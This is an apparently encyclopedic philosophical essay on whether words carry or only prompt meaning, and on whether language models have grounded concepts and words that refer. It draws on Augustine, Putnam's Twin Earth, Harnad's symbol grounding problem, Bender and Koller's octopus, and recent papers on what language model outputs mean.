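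## Arguments that words prompt meaning instead of carrying it

Rane and colleagues warned that a conversation does not guarantee either party access to the other's concepts. An older argument explains how a conversation can go well all the same. On this view, words carry no meaning from speaker to hearer. They only prompt the hearer to produce a meaning of her own, which may or may not resemble the speaker's. The argument has five steps:

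1. Only sounds, marks or gestures pass from a speaker to a hearer.
2. A sound, mark or gesture has no content apart from someone who interprets it.
3. So no content passes from the speaker to the hearer.
4. A hearer who understands the speaker ends up with some content.
5. So the hearer must build that content from what she already has, such as her concepts, her memories and her knowledge of the language.

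Hardly anyone disputes step 1, so the argument depends on step 2. Step 2 is plainly true if it means only that a word's sound does not determine its meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives the example of "boot", which means footwear in Canada but in Britain can also mean the storage space at the back of a car.

A word may still have a meaning beyond the one each hearer gives it. A banknote is printed paper that has value only because of people's habits, but someone who finds a ten-pound note cannot decide that it is worth fifty. When a buyer hands the note to a seller, its value goes with it. If words have public meanings in a similar way, step 3 is false, because a speaker can pass on a meaning by passing on a sound. A weaker form of step 5 still holds, because a hearer must bring knowledge of the language and the concepts that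 go with it to hear more than a noise.

### A code agreed beforehand

A message consisting only of "1" shows how much the receiver may need to know already to understand it. If she has just asked how many eggs are left, it means one egg is left. If she asked the sender to rate his pain out of ten, it means he is in very little pain. If they agreed that morning that 1 would mean "come and fetch me" and 2 would mean "I'm staying", it means he wants her to fetch him. If she asked nothing and they agreed nothing, she learns only that someone typed it.

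Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication (1948) describes the same arrangement for telegraphs and telephones. The sender and the receiver each have a list of possible messages and a code that links messages to signals. *Place is the code* (Coyne, 2020) quotes the linguist Michael Reddy's description of how the receiver uses the code and its own copy of the list to repeat the sender's selection. Choosing among *n* equally likely messages takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* binary digits, so two messages need one digit and eight need three, whatever the messages are about. The signal narrows down options that the receiver must already have.

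People can agree on a code by talking only if they already understand the words they use to do so. Some shared uses of words must therefore begin without explicit agreement, and experiments on how speakers coordinate show people developing shared uses in this way.

### Augustine on signs and teaching

Augustine wrote *De Magistro* ("The Teacher") around 389 as a dialogue with his son Adeodatus about whether one person can teach another anything by speaking. *Signs, language and knowledge in Augustine's De Magistro* (Motloch, 2024) explains that they first conclude that nobody can teach anything without signs. Even pointing uses a sign, because a pointing finger is itself one. Explaining words with more words also relies on signs, and Augustine compares it to scratching one hand with the other while the fingers are intertwined, when only their owner can tell which fingers itch and which are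 relieving the itch. A teacher might answer "What is walking?" by walking, but the learner could take walking to mean hurrying, or going exactly that far.

Augustine then reverses the conclusion. A man who knows nothing about bird-catching can watch a bird-catcher at work and, if he is intelligent enough, understand the craft without any sign. Augustine argues that signs by themselves teach nothing. His example is "sarabarae", an obscure word from the Book of Daniel. If someone tells him that it means a kind of head-covering, he can follow the explanation only because he has already learned what heads and coverings are by seeing them.

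Nawar (2015), in *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding*, points out that Augustine discusses two kinds of understanding: knowing what a head is and knowing what the word "head" means. Augustine thinks people must know what a thing is before they can learn what the word for it means, and that they learn what perceptible things are by perceiving them. Words can still direct a person's attention, though Augustine struggled to say what the word "nothing" directs it to.

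Augustine thinks that when a speaker describes something perceptible that is not present, the words only remind a hearer who has seen it, while a hearer who has not seen it believes the speaker but does not learn.

### Learning facts from what people say

This seems to conflict with the fact that people learn from testimony all the time. Augustine raises the objection himself, using the biblical story of three boys who came out unharmed after King Nebuchadnezzar threw them into a furnace. He replies that he already knew what boys, furnaces, fire and being unharmed were, and that he believes the story but does not *know* that it happened. Nawar takes him to mean infallible knowledge, which no testimony can provide. By that standard nobody knows their own date of birth, so it is more reasonable to say that words can teach facts and to ask what the hearer contributes.

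Nawar gives the example of a woman whose neighbour tells her "your cat ate my parrot". She already knows what cats and parrots are, but she still learns something. Augustine's defenders can reply that she has only learned a new combination of concepts she already had. This reply explains a great deal, because a small vocabulary allows many combinations. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, a speaker can form 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, sentences of the form "the cat ate the parrot". Someone who knows those 1,100 words can understand any of these sentences on first hearing.

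But anyone who gives this reply concedes that the woman received something from her neighbour. She already had the concepts, and she learned from the sentence which of them to combine and in what order. Picking one sentence out of 100 million equally likely ones takes about 27 binary digits. So the words conveyed a selection, as "1" does when people have agreed on a code, even if they did not convey the concepts.

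It is harder to say whether words can give a hearer a new concept. Augustine allowed that the mind can enlarge, shrink and alter what it has perceived, so Nawar thinks he would let someone who has seen other birds imagine a flamingo. But Augustine worried that the result might be wrong. He could remember Carthage because he had seen it, but he had to make up his image of Alexandria from what people told him. Nawar's modern example is churidars, long South Asian trousers that are baggy at the hips and tight at the ankles. Someone who reads this description may imagine something quite different and fail to recognise real churidars. If she imagines them correctly, she has been lucky. This is a fair criticism of short descriptions, but a page of measurements and a sewing pattern would leave much less to luck.

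The reply fits a concept such as electron less well. Nobody has seen an electron, and no combination of everyday concepts defines one. Students acquire the concept largely from sentences about charge, atoms and current, and they only partly understand each of these until they have learned something about the others. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued instead that basic concepts must be innate, because people learn a word by guessing what it means and can guess only meanings they are already able to think. Critics found it hard to believe that a concept such as carburettor is innate.

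### Humboldt and Reddy

Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian linguist and statesman, thought a hearer's concept would generally differ from the speaker's. He argued in *On Language* (1836) that a speaker touches the same link in the hearer's chain of ideas, as if striking the same note on another instrument, and each forms a corresponding but not identical concept. He denied that people understand each other by exchanging signs for things, or by causing each other to form exactly the same concept. A Humboldt scholar interviewed in McElvenny (2022) says he opposed a view going back to Aristotle, that people everywhere think in the same way and languages only give them different signs for the same ideas.

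Humboldt also insisted that language is an activity. First Things' *Vehicle, Mirror, Organ* quotes his remark that writing is only an "incomplete, mummy-like preservation" of speech, which the reader has to bring back to life. But the five steps alone don't lead to his conclusion about concepts. If hearers build meanings from their own materials, the results will differ only if the materials or the ways of building differ. Humboldt had reason to think they do, because each person has learned the language through different experiences, but the size of the difference has to be measured.

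Reddy's essay "The Conduit Metaphor" (1979) examines how English speakers describe communication. As Grady summarises it, they talk as if language were a pipe, and as if speakers put thoughts into words, the words contained the thoughts, and hearers took them out. For example, people say that it is hard to put a concept into words, or that Harry fills his paragraphs with meaning.

Reddy suggested another picture, in which people live in separate sectors of a compound, each with different terrain, and can exchange drawings but not tools or materials. One of them lives among trees, invents a rake for clearing leaves and sends out the plans. Another lives among rocks, builds it partly out of stone and decides that it must be for digging up rocks. They can find out that they disagree only by exchanging more drawings and thinking hard about them. The toolmakers have to work each time to understand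 each other, whereas the pipe picture implies that communication succeeds unless somebody makes a mistake.

Humanist's *problematic metaphors* reproduces a passage in which Reddy applied this to culture. He thought that culture can exist only inside people, who have to "regrow" it, and that they do not preserve it by producing and storing more and more signals.

The idioms are weak evidence of what people believe, since people also say that the sun rises without thinking that it goes round the Earth. Reddy's story of the toolmakers is a better argument, because it shows how two people can follow the same instructions correctly and still end up with different things. But both toolmakers must be able to read the drawings, so the story also depends on a shared code.

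### Words as cues

Some psychologists have used the same idea to explain how people process language. David Rumelhart proposed in the 1970s that words are clues that listeners use to work out a meaning. Jeffrey Elman later argued that a word is a stimulus that acts directly on the listener's mental state, and that there may be no mental dictionary in which to look it up. In the small networks that Elman trained to predict the next word, each word changed the network's internal state in a way that depended on what came before it.

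People depend on context in a similar way. Elman and his colleagues found that people read "spelling" faster after "The journalist checked the" than after "The mechanic checked the". Readers apparently expect different things after "checked" depending on who is doing the checking.

These findings count against the idea that each word contributes one fixed definition, but they do not show that words have no meaning. For a given word, *f* gives a rule for how that word changes any earlier state. This rule can stay the same in every context, and a theorist could reasonably call it the word's meaning. Two listeners with much the same rule share something about the word even when it leads them to different thoughts.

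Gary Lupyan and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2012) found that people recognised a picture of a dog faster after hearing the word "dog" than after hearing a bark. Lupyan's explanation is that a bark comes from a particular dog of a particular size and mood, while people use the word for all dogs, so the word brings to mind what is typical of dogs. The experiment supports the claim that words are unusually good cues, but reaction times don't show whether words are *only* cues.

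In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) extend a similar view to machines. They define a symbol as a pattern of behaviour that expresses meaning but is not meaningful in itself, so each user has to learn what symbols mean. Smoke is a sign of fire whether or not anyone has agreed that it is, but puffs of smoke are symbols only for someone who communicates with smoke signals. They also define a symbol as the rendering of a social norm. Since a norm belongs to a community, a single user can get it wrong, just as one person can be wrong about the value of a banknote.

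### What the speaker intends

If words were only cues, it would be hard to say what makes an interpretation a *mis*interpretation. A yawn may lead a guest to believe that his host is bored, but the host did not mean anything by it. Paul Grice's account of meaning, which he first published in 1957, explains the difference by looking at the speaker. Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, sets out three conditions. A speaker means something by an utterance if she intends that:

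1. her audience will come to believe it;
2. her audience will recognise that she intends this;
3. her audience will come to believe it because they recognise her intention.

The third condition is the least obvious. Grice imagined showing a man a photograph of the man's wife behaving too familiarly with someone else. The photograph would persuade him even if he had found it in the street, so it does not matter whether he recognises anyone's intention. If Grice had drawn the scene instead, the drawing would persuade the man only if he realised that Grice was trying to tell him something. Grice concluded that only the drawing meant something in the relevant sense.

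Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an example in which the speaker's intention outweighs the natural interpretation. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they think she means that kind of bat and has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, what she said depends at least partly on which kind of bat she had in mind, even though nobody else understood her.

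A speaker cannot make a word mean whatever she likes just by intending it. Someone in Toronto who says "There is something in the boot" cannot expect Canadians to think of a car, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say she therefore cannot properly intend them to. On Grice's account, the hearer still has to infer the speaker's intention from the words and the situation, but her inference can be right or wrong. The account is compatible with step 5 and incompatible with the idea that a word means only what a hearer makes of it.

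### Machines that leave the meaning to the reader

According to the five-step argument, human speakers also leave the meaning to the listener, so Roitblat's complaint that language models do this cannot capture the whole difference between people and models. His case depends on his further claim that a human speaker starts from concepts and a model does not.

Roitblat's evidence includes a test of ChatGPT. He asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more, and it replied that they weigh the same, even though it also mentioned that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. He found 4,750 web results for the familiar trick question about a pound of lead and a pound of feathers, but only one for his version, posted after the model was trained. He concluded that the answer was determined by the question's similarity in wording to the familiar one, not by its meaning.

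That is a plausible explanation of the mistake, but one answer from a 2024 model is weak evidence that no language model has concepts. People make similar mistakes. When psychologists asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answered "two", though they knew the ark was Noah's. We don't conclude from this that they lack the concept of Noah. Roitblat himself thinks a machine could in principle understand, if it connected words to something like small theories of how things work.

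Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the stronger conclusion that the outputs of language models have no meaning at all. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have intentions of the right kind.

They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences, such as the one about the bat. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman, which gives four interpretations even if neither word refers to anyone else. They think that only the speaker's intention can select one. They then extend the point to every word. The word "boot" gets its meaning from a community's conventions, and a speaker's intention determines whether she is following the British or the Canadian ones. She doesn't need to think about conventions when she speaks.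 It is enough that a thought about a car boot explains why she says what she says.

To support the second premise, they point out that engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans. They say a network has no way of knowing whether its numbers stand for English or for amino acids. Its training rewards it only for predicting the next piece of text, so any intentions it had would be about that prediction. Bennett also denies that current models intend what readers take them to mean. He thinks intentions come from goals and goals from feelings, and he proposes simulating human feelings in machines that are supposed to mean what they say.

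### The reply from public convention

Many philosophers would reject the first premise. They say that an English sentence has the meaning that the conventions of English give it, whoever or whatever produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version by Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that a model learns from words with a history of meaningful use, not from bare marks, and can use those words with the meanings they have acquired. The same paper considers Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with a photocopier, which intends nothing but can make a copy of *Silent Spring* that is as meaningful as the original.

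Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a speaker takes over a word's meaning only if she intends to. In an example of Kripke's, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. They agree that photocopies have meaning, but only because the copier preserves the words that Rachel Carson wrote and meant. A model usually produces sentences that nobody wrote. They compare these sentences to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader can pretend that a competent speaker produced it, and may even learn something, but the trail itself means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers supply this way "ersatz".

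The ant is a poor comparison for a chatbot, because its trail resembles English only by chance. A railway announcement is a closer one. A computer joins recorded phrases to produce "The train at platform two is for Leeds", and perhaps nobody intended that sentence. If the train goes to York, passengers will say that the announcement was false, and they will not think they are pretending. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the railway's staff intended the system to make announcements with their usual English meanings. The company behind a chatbot has a similar general intention, though it has much less control over what the chatbot produces.

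Public convention does less to settle which meaning a word has when convention gives it two. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is still no fact about which kind of bat it means, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector for both meanings. But that is true only of the word's initial vector, which later layers of the network adjust to the context.

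This matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye require so little of a human speaker. If Sita's intention is a thought about the animal that explains why she says "bat", researchers can ask whether a model has one internal state for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and which one leads it to produce the word. How engineers trained the model does not settle either question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that such a state is *about* bats, but they would then be relying on a view about whether anything in a model can refer to the world.

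The dispute about outputs also leaves open whether a model has concepts. The railway announcement can be true or false even though the computer has no concept of Leeds. A woman who talks in her sleep may intend nothing by her words, but she still has the concepts she had when awake.

### When prompting succeeds

Suppose a cook asks for the red pepper, and his colour-blind assistant hands him the right one because she remembers where it was. The request has succeeded, but her concept of red may differ from his. The difference might appear if he asked for ten more red peppers from an unfamiliar shelf. Repeated success in varied cases is therefore better evidence of a shared concept than a single success, though behaviour alone can't prove that the concept is shared.

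Prompting can also fail between people who have the same concept. Two botanists may have concepts of the birch that no test could tell apart, but if one speaks only Finnish and the other only Portuguese, neither can prompt the other's concept with a word.

The five steps also don't show that speaker and hearer have different concepts. Two bakers can make identical loaves from the same printed recipe if they use the same flour, oven and method, even though no bread passes between them. Similarly, people have similar senses and brains and grow up among others who correct them, so they may often build the same concept from a word, or nearly the same one. A language model is very different from people in these respects, which is a reason to expect some differences in its concepts. But different ingredients and methods can sometimes produce the same loaf, so these differences don't rule out shared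 concepts.

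## Whether meaning needs contact with the world

A large difference between people and text-trained models is that people have encountered many of the things their words refer to. A person learns "tomato" while seeing tomatoes, whereas the model learns it from other words. A concept's external grounding is its connection to the world through perception, action or causal history, as opposed to its connections to other concepts. Philosophers disagree about whether a concept needs external grounding, and about whether each thinker has to make the connection herself or can get it from other people.

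### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition she looks up leads only to more Chinese characters. If she already speaks English, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, using a language they know, word frequencies and guesses about what an ancient people would write about. Harnad thought that she could never begin without a first language, even if she had access to the whole of Chinese literature.

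The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, not only to the people who read its output. Harnad was thinking of programs that follow explicit rules for rearranging symbols according to their shapes. John Searle had compared such a program to a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to answer written Chinese questions, producing answers that people outside understand but he doesn't.

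Harnad thought that engineers who would just add a camera to the program greatly underestimate how hard it is to pick out the things its symbols refer to. Nunes and Antunes cite Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that had sensors, built a model of its surroundings, made plans and carried them out. The meanings of Shakey's symbols still came from its programmers, who had specified what each one stood for.

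Harnad's own solution has three layers. The lowest stores copies of sensory input, which let a system judge how alike two horses look. The next keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else the system might mistake for a horse, so that it can identify one. He suggested that a neural network could learn these features. The top layer combines the names of categories. A system that can identify horses and stripes can define a zebra as a horse with stripes, and could then recognise the first zebra it sees. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Locke similarly thought that someone who already knew the colours could learn what a rainbow is from a description.

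Harnad proposed two tests for such a system. Its symbols must combine by rules in a way that people can systematically interpret, and it must be able to "discriminate, identify and describe" everything the symbols refer to. He thought the symbols of a system that passed both would have meanings of their own, though he admitted that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning. Taken literally, the second test is too strict, because people fail it when they use the words "elm" and "beech" without being able to tell the trees apart, as many English speakers do.

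### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Hilary Putnam (1975) said that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head does not determine what her words refer to, a view called externalism.

His best-known argument for it describes a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, rain and taps is not H<sub>2</sub>O. The liquid has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ, but it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth at that time, has a double on Twin Earth with the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam held that Oscar's "water" nevertheless refers to H<sub>2</sub>O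 and his double's refers to XYZ. If Oscar had called a glass of XYZ water, he would have been wrong, though nobody could have detected the mistake for about another fifty years.

Putnam argued that chemists discovered what "water" had applied to all along, rather than narrowing the meaning of a word that covered both liquids in 1750. His argument relies on how people explain the word. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means to include whatever is the same liquid as most of what his community calls water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, he takes the explanation back. Whether another sample is the same liquid is a matter for investigation, so chemists could settle it without changing the word's meaning.

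This answer depends on speakers wanting to name an underlying kind. That is plausible for water and gold but much less so for red. If the tomatoes on Twin Earth got their colour from a different pigment, most people would still call them red.

A human body contains a lot of water, so Oscar and his double could not really be physical duplicates. Putnam's second example avoids this problem. On Twin Earth, people make their pans from molybdenum and call it "aluminium", and they call aluminium "molybdenum". A person who knows nothing about metals could be in the same state as his double while their words refer to different metals. Some critics reply that what a person is thinking about is part of his psychological state, so the doubles would be in different states. Even if they are right, two men whose bodies were identical inside could still be talking about different metals.

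By this argument, even if a model's internal states matched Oscar's in every detail, that would not show that the model's word "water" refers to what Oscar's does. Oscar's concept and his double's correspond, but they are not strictly the same if reference is part of their content.

On the other hand, two thinkers can differ greatly inside and still refer to the same thing. Putnam knew far less about elms than a forester does, but he could rely on foresters to determine which trees "elm" applied to. A machine with very unusual internal workings might refer to elms in the same way, if it had the right kind of connection to the community of English speakers. Shared reference would not give the machine a forester's knowledge, just as it did not give Putnam that knowledge.

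### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) started much of the present dispute about text-trained models with *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. By form they meant anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a person can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. People usually want to communicate about something outside language, such as a window they want opened. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller saw no way for a system to learn the pairing from text.

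In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. During small talk A may notice nothing. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similarly worded messages. Finally a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller said the octopus would fail at this point. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they asked it a similar question.

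Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had read only the chat of two islanders, while a modern model has learned from survival guides and reports of bear attacks, so the octopus may have failed only because it had read too little. Bender and Koller expected this reply and said that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But their argument assumes that a system must either grasp meaning or memorise, and models are too small to work like Block's lookup table.

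Even if the octopus gave good advice, it would also be unable to pick out the coconut if someone set a coconut, a rope and a mango in front of it. Giving advice in text does not test this ability.

Bender and Koller also imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, then asking it to run a program. They thought it would fail because the text of a program does not include what happens when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that published code contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could conceivably learn from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They counted this as partial grounding.

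This concession is larger than it looks, because learning such regularities helps a system predict text even if no one has told it what a unit test is. Ordinary writing also records the results of people's actions, such as comments under a recipe about how the cake turned out. The two cases still differ, because a program's output can itself be text, while a comment about a cake only describes it.

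Part of their case comes from research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers learn more words when a caregiver names what they are already looking at. In another experiment, babies in English-speaking families learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from television. These findings show that children need company to learn a language. They are weaker evidence that recordings fail to teach because they lack meaning, since the babies did not learn the sounds of Mandarin from television either, and those sounds are part of the language's form.

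### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply to the sceptics with arguments from externalism. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". If Luke texts this sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

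The explanation comes from Saul Kripke, who described reference as a chain. Someone names a thing, other people learn the name from them, and later speakers learn it from those people. Luke joined the chain that leads back to Peano by reading a single line. A model that learned from the same line has a word with the same history. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, that history connects the word to Peano whether or not the model has access to the history, just as it does for Luke, who is wrong about whom the name refers to.

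Bender and Koller asked whether a system could *learn* how words relate to things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words *are* related to things, so both pairs could be right. Suppose the woman with the Chinese dictionary copies out the definition of "zebra" because she likes the look of it. An externalist could say the characters on her page still refer to zebras, horses and stripes. But she could not recognise a zebra from them, and nobody would say she had the concept of one.

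Mandelkern and Linzen's final example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He learns to use it well and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". If so, a speaker can refer to things in the outside world without having perceived anything in it. The example is weaker evidence that exposure to text is sufficient. Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and we trust his words partly because he has something he wants to communicate. The story also assumes that he could learn to use the screen, which Harnad would deny.

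### Whether training on text is taking part

Whether a model's use of "Peano" refers to Peano then depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose use of the name goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's fluent conversation counts in favour of membership, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They consider the objection that members must draw the usual inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". This is not much of an obstacle, because connections between words are what a model can best learn from text. They take more seriously the objection that a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use words as her community does. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention, and warn against asking more of a model than of a child.

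Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model cannot defer to other speakers as a person does. They say that a student who reads about the mathematician Peano defers to others because he has acquired a concept of Peano, and that this concept explains why he uses the name. If he later named a pet Peano, he would need a second concept to explain what he said about the pet. They think that models have nothing comparable to these concepts.

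They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its text had exactly the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same internal numbers as one trained on English. They conclude that models do not respond to meaning. But Oscar and his double also match internally while living in communities whose words refer to different things, and externalists do not conclude that the men's words refer to nothing. The example shows that a model's numbers alone do not determine what its words refer to, which externalists already believe.

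Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to a rule proposed by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, under which a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of a model's information under the name "Muhammad" came from the famous boxer, a chatbot telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to any rule based only on training, but it is weaker if reference can also depend on the conversation in which the customer gave his name.

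Learning from a community's text is more like overhearing its conversations than taking part in them. During the first stage of training, the model only predicts text and does not communicate with anyone. If the text says that Peano proved the theorem, predicting "Gödel" counts as an error. Luke, by contrast, would withdraw his claim if his teacher corrected him, because he meant to talk about the same man as everyone else.

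A chatbot in use comes closer to taking part. People ask it questions, act on its answers and complain when they are false, and it can withdraw a claim. But the correction lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the chatbot keeps notes or its developer retrains it.

Suppose a student first meets the name "Peano" in a chatbot's answer and then asks her teacher about him. The teacher will rightly take her to be asking about Peano, so the chain of uses has run through the chatbot. This doesn't show that the chatbot refers to anybody, because a library book could have passed on the name in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model does. The words could refer even if the model had no concept of Peano, as with the railway announcement about Leeds.

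### Working around the problem

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* holds that models do not solve the symbol grounding problem but work around it, by using text whose words people have already connected to the world. It compares two routes from a person's question, *h*, to claims about the world. On one route the person consults reliable human writing and interprets it, which gives a set of supported claims, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*). On the other route she prompts a model and interprets its output, which gives the set *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

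*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

that is, if every claim in it is also in the human set. For example, if an airline's documents contain one rule about refunds and its chatbot gives both that rule and an invented one, the answer is unsound.

Soundness differs from truth, because a model may repeat mistakes in human writing. It also differs from grounding, which the analysis represents in its diagram with an arrow labelled "experience" that leads from people directly to the world. The model's route has no such arrow. According to the analysis, people ground their words by perceiving and handling things, receiving reliable information about them, and belonging to communities in which they must justify what they say. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that the sentence is true.

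The diagram omits the arrow by assumption, so the mathematics does not prove that models lack grounding. The human route through written sources does not use the arrow either. Most people have learned from others which city is the capital of France, and the analysis accepts that such testimony can connect a person to Paris. Denying a model the same connection requires some further difference, such as a human reader's experience of other cities or her responsibility for what she says. The analysis itself cites the philosopher Guy Dove, who argues that people's knowledge of meanings is only partly grounded in perception and action and also depends on language.

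In their 2025 paper, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more optimistic. They suggest that a model's internal states might refer to things because people rated its answers during training or, in some limited domains, because prediction alone has produced states that track the world. The analysis replies that any such tracking is parasitic on the people who wrote the text. The tracking does originate with them, but a model can still be connected to the world through other people, as Putnam's "elm" example showed. The dependence matters more when the text is wrong. If every source gave the same wrong colour for tomatoes, a person could check by looking at one, but a model with only text could not.

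Some of this disagreement is about which theory of meaning to apply. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) uses the theories of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, though he allows that other theories might better fit how models operate. Frege held that a name has a sense, a way of presenting its bearer, which determines what the name refers to. A model's vectors might be taken as senses, since they represent what the model has learned about a word and its context, but Twin Earth would then be a problem for them as it is for human senses. Russell treated most ordinary names as shortened descriptions, which has the awkward result that Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel.

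Schüle also disagrees with Mollo and Millière about training on human ratings. He thinks it mainly controls a model's output and leaves its grasp of meaning largely unchanged, because earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. This shows that the abilities do not come from the ratings, but the ratings could still add a connection to the world, since on Mollo and Millière's view that connection depends on what the training selected the model's states to do.

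### Adding images and actions

Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with other data, but they thought the two would have to be linked. They imagined a model with large collections of English text and photographs, but nothing to show which sentences went with which pictures. They considered it obviously unfair to ask this model how many dogs in a photograph were jumping. This assumes that the model could not match words to pictures by comparing the relations among the words with the relations among the pictures, an assumption researchers can test.

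Captioned photographs provide the missing link between words and the things they describe. A model trained on them can pass part of Harnad's test by picking out the tomato in a picture and saying whether it is ripe. It can also use the picture to detect the error in a text that calls the tomato blue. Tools provide other checks. A model can run a program to get its output, and the reading it gets from an online thermometer depends on the temperature, not on what people have written about it. The categorical analysis cites work by Carta and colleagues, who trained language models in interactive environments where the models' actions had consequences. It acknowledges that such training improves the fit between language and action in limited domains.

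According to the analysis, even cameras and robot bodies do not provide what people have, because the machine processes digital data and does not experience the world. But human eyes also turn light into signals, and Harnad's own scheme begins with what reaches a sensory surface. The objection may be that the machine feels nothing, which is a point about consciousness that better data would not answer. If the objection is instead that still pictures are a poor substitute for handling things, then video, touch and movement should gradually reduce the difference.

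Perception can also connect a word to the wrong thing, as it did for the classifier that applied "wolf" to snow. And images do not solve the Twin Earth problem, because a photograph of XYZ looks just like a photograph of water. Suppose engineers trained a model on text and pictures from Earth, then pointed its camera at a lake on Twin Earth. It would apply the word "water" to the lake, as a tourist from Earth would. If both are mistaken, it is because they learned the word on Earth, a fact that the view of the lake does not reveal.

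## Concepts with nothing in the world to refer to

An empty concept, such as unicorn, has nothing in the world to refer to. Engineers can point a camera at a tomato, but not at a unicorn. People understand the word "unicorn" anyway, so its meaning cannot depend on contact with unicorns. A machine's lack of contact with the world may therefore be a smaller obstacle for some concepts than for others.

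### Augustine on "if" and "nothing"

In *De Magistro*, Augustine asks his son Adeodatus to explain a line of Virgil about the fall of Troy, "If it pleases the gods that nothing remains of so great a city". They have agreed that words are signs and that every sign signifies something, so Adeodatus has to say what each word in the line signifies. He suggests that "if" signifies doubt. "Nothing" is harder, because if it signifies something, there seems to be a thing that it signifies, and if it doesn't, it is not a sign.

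Augustine proposes that "nothing" signifies a state of mind, that of someone who looks for a thing and finds, or thinks he finds, that it does not exist. Motloch regards this as a stopgap, since later in the dialogue states of mind do not count as things that words signify. The proposal also gets the subject wrong, because someone who says that nothing remains of Troy is talking about Troy, and whether he is right does not depend on his state of mind. Augustine moves on with a joke that people might think him and his son silly if they let nothing hold them up, as Wills (2018) retells it in *Using the Brain You Gave Me*.

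Modern logic has a better answer, which Motloch sets out. The end of the line becomes

¬∃*x* RemainsOf(*x*, Troy),

or "there is no *x* such that *x* remains of Troy". The work of "nothing" is now done by ¬∃*x*, which names neither an object nor a state of mind. Homer made a joke out of treating such a word as a name. Odysseus tells the Cyclops that he is called Nobody, and when the blinded Cyclops shouts that Nobody has hurt him, his neighbours conclude that he has no attacker.

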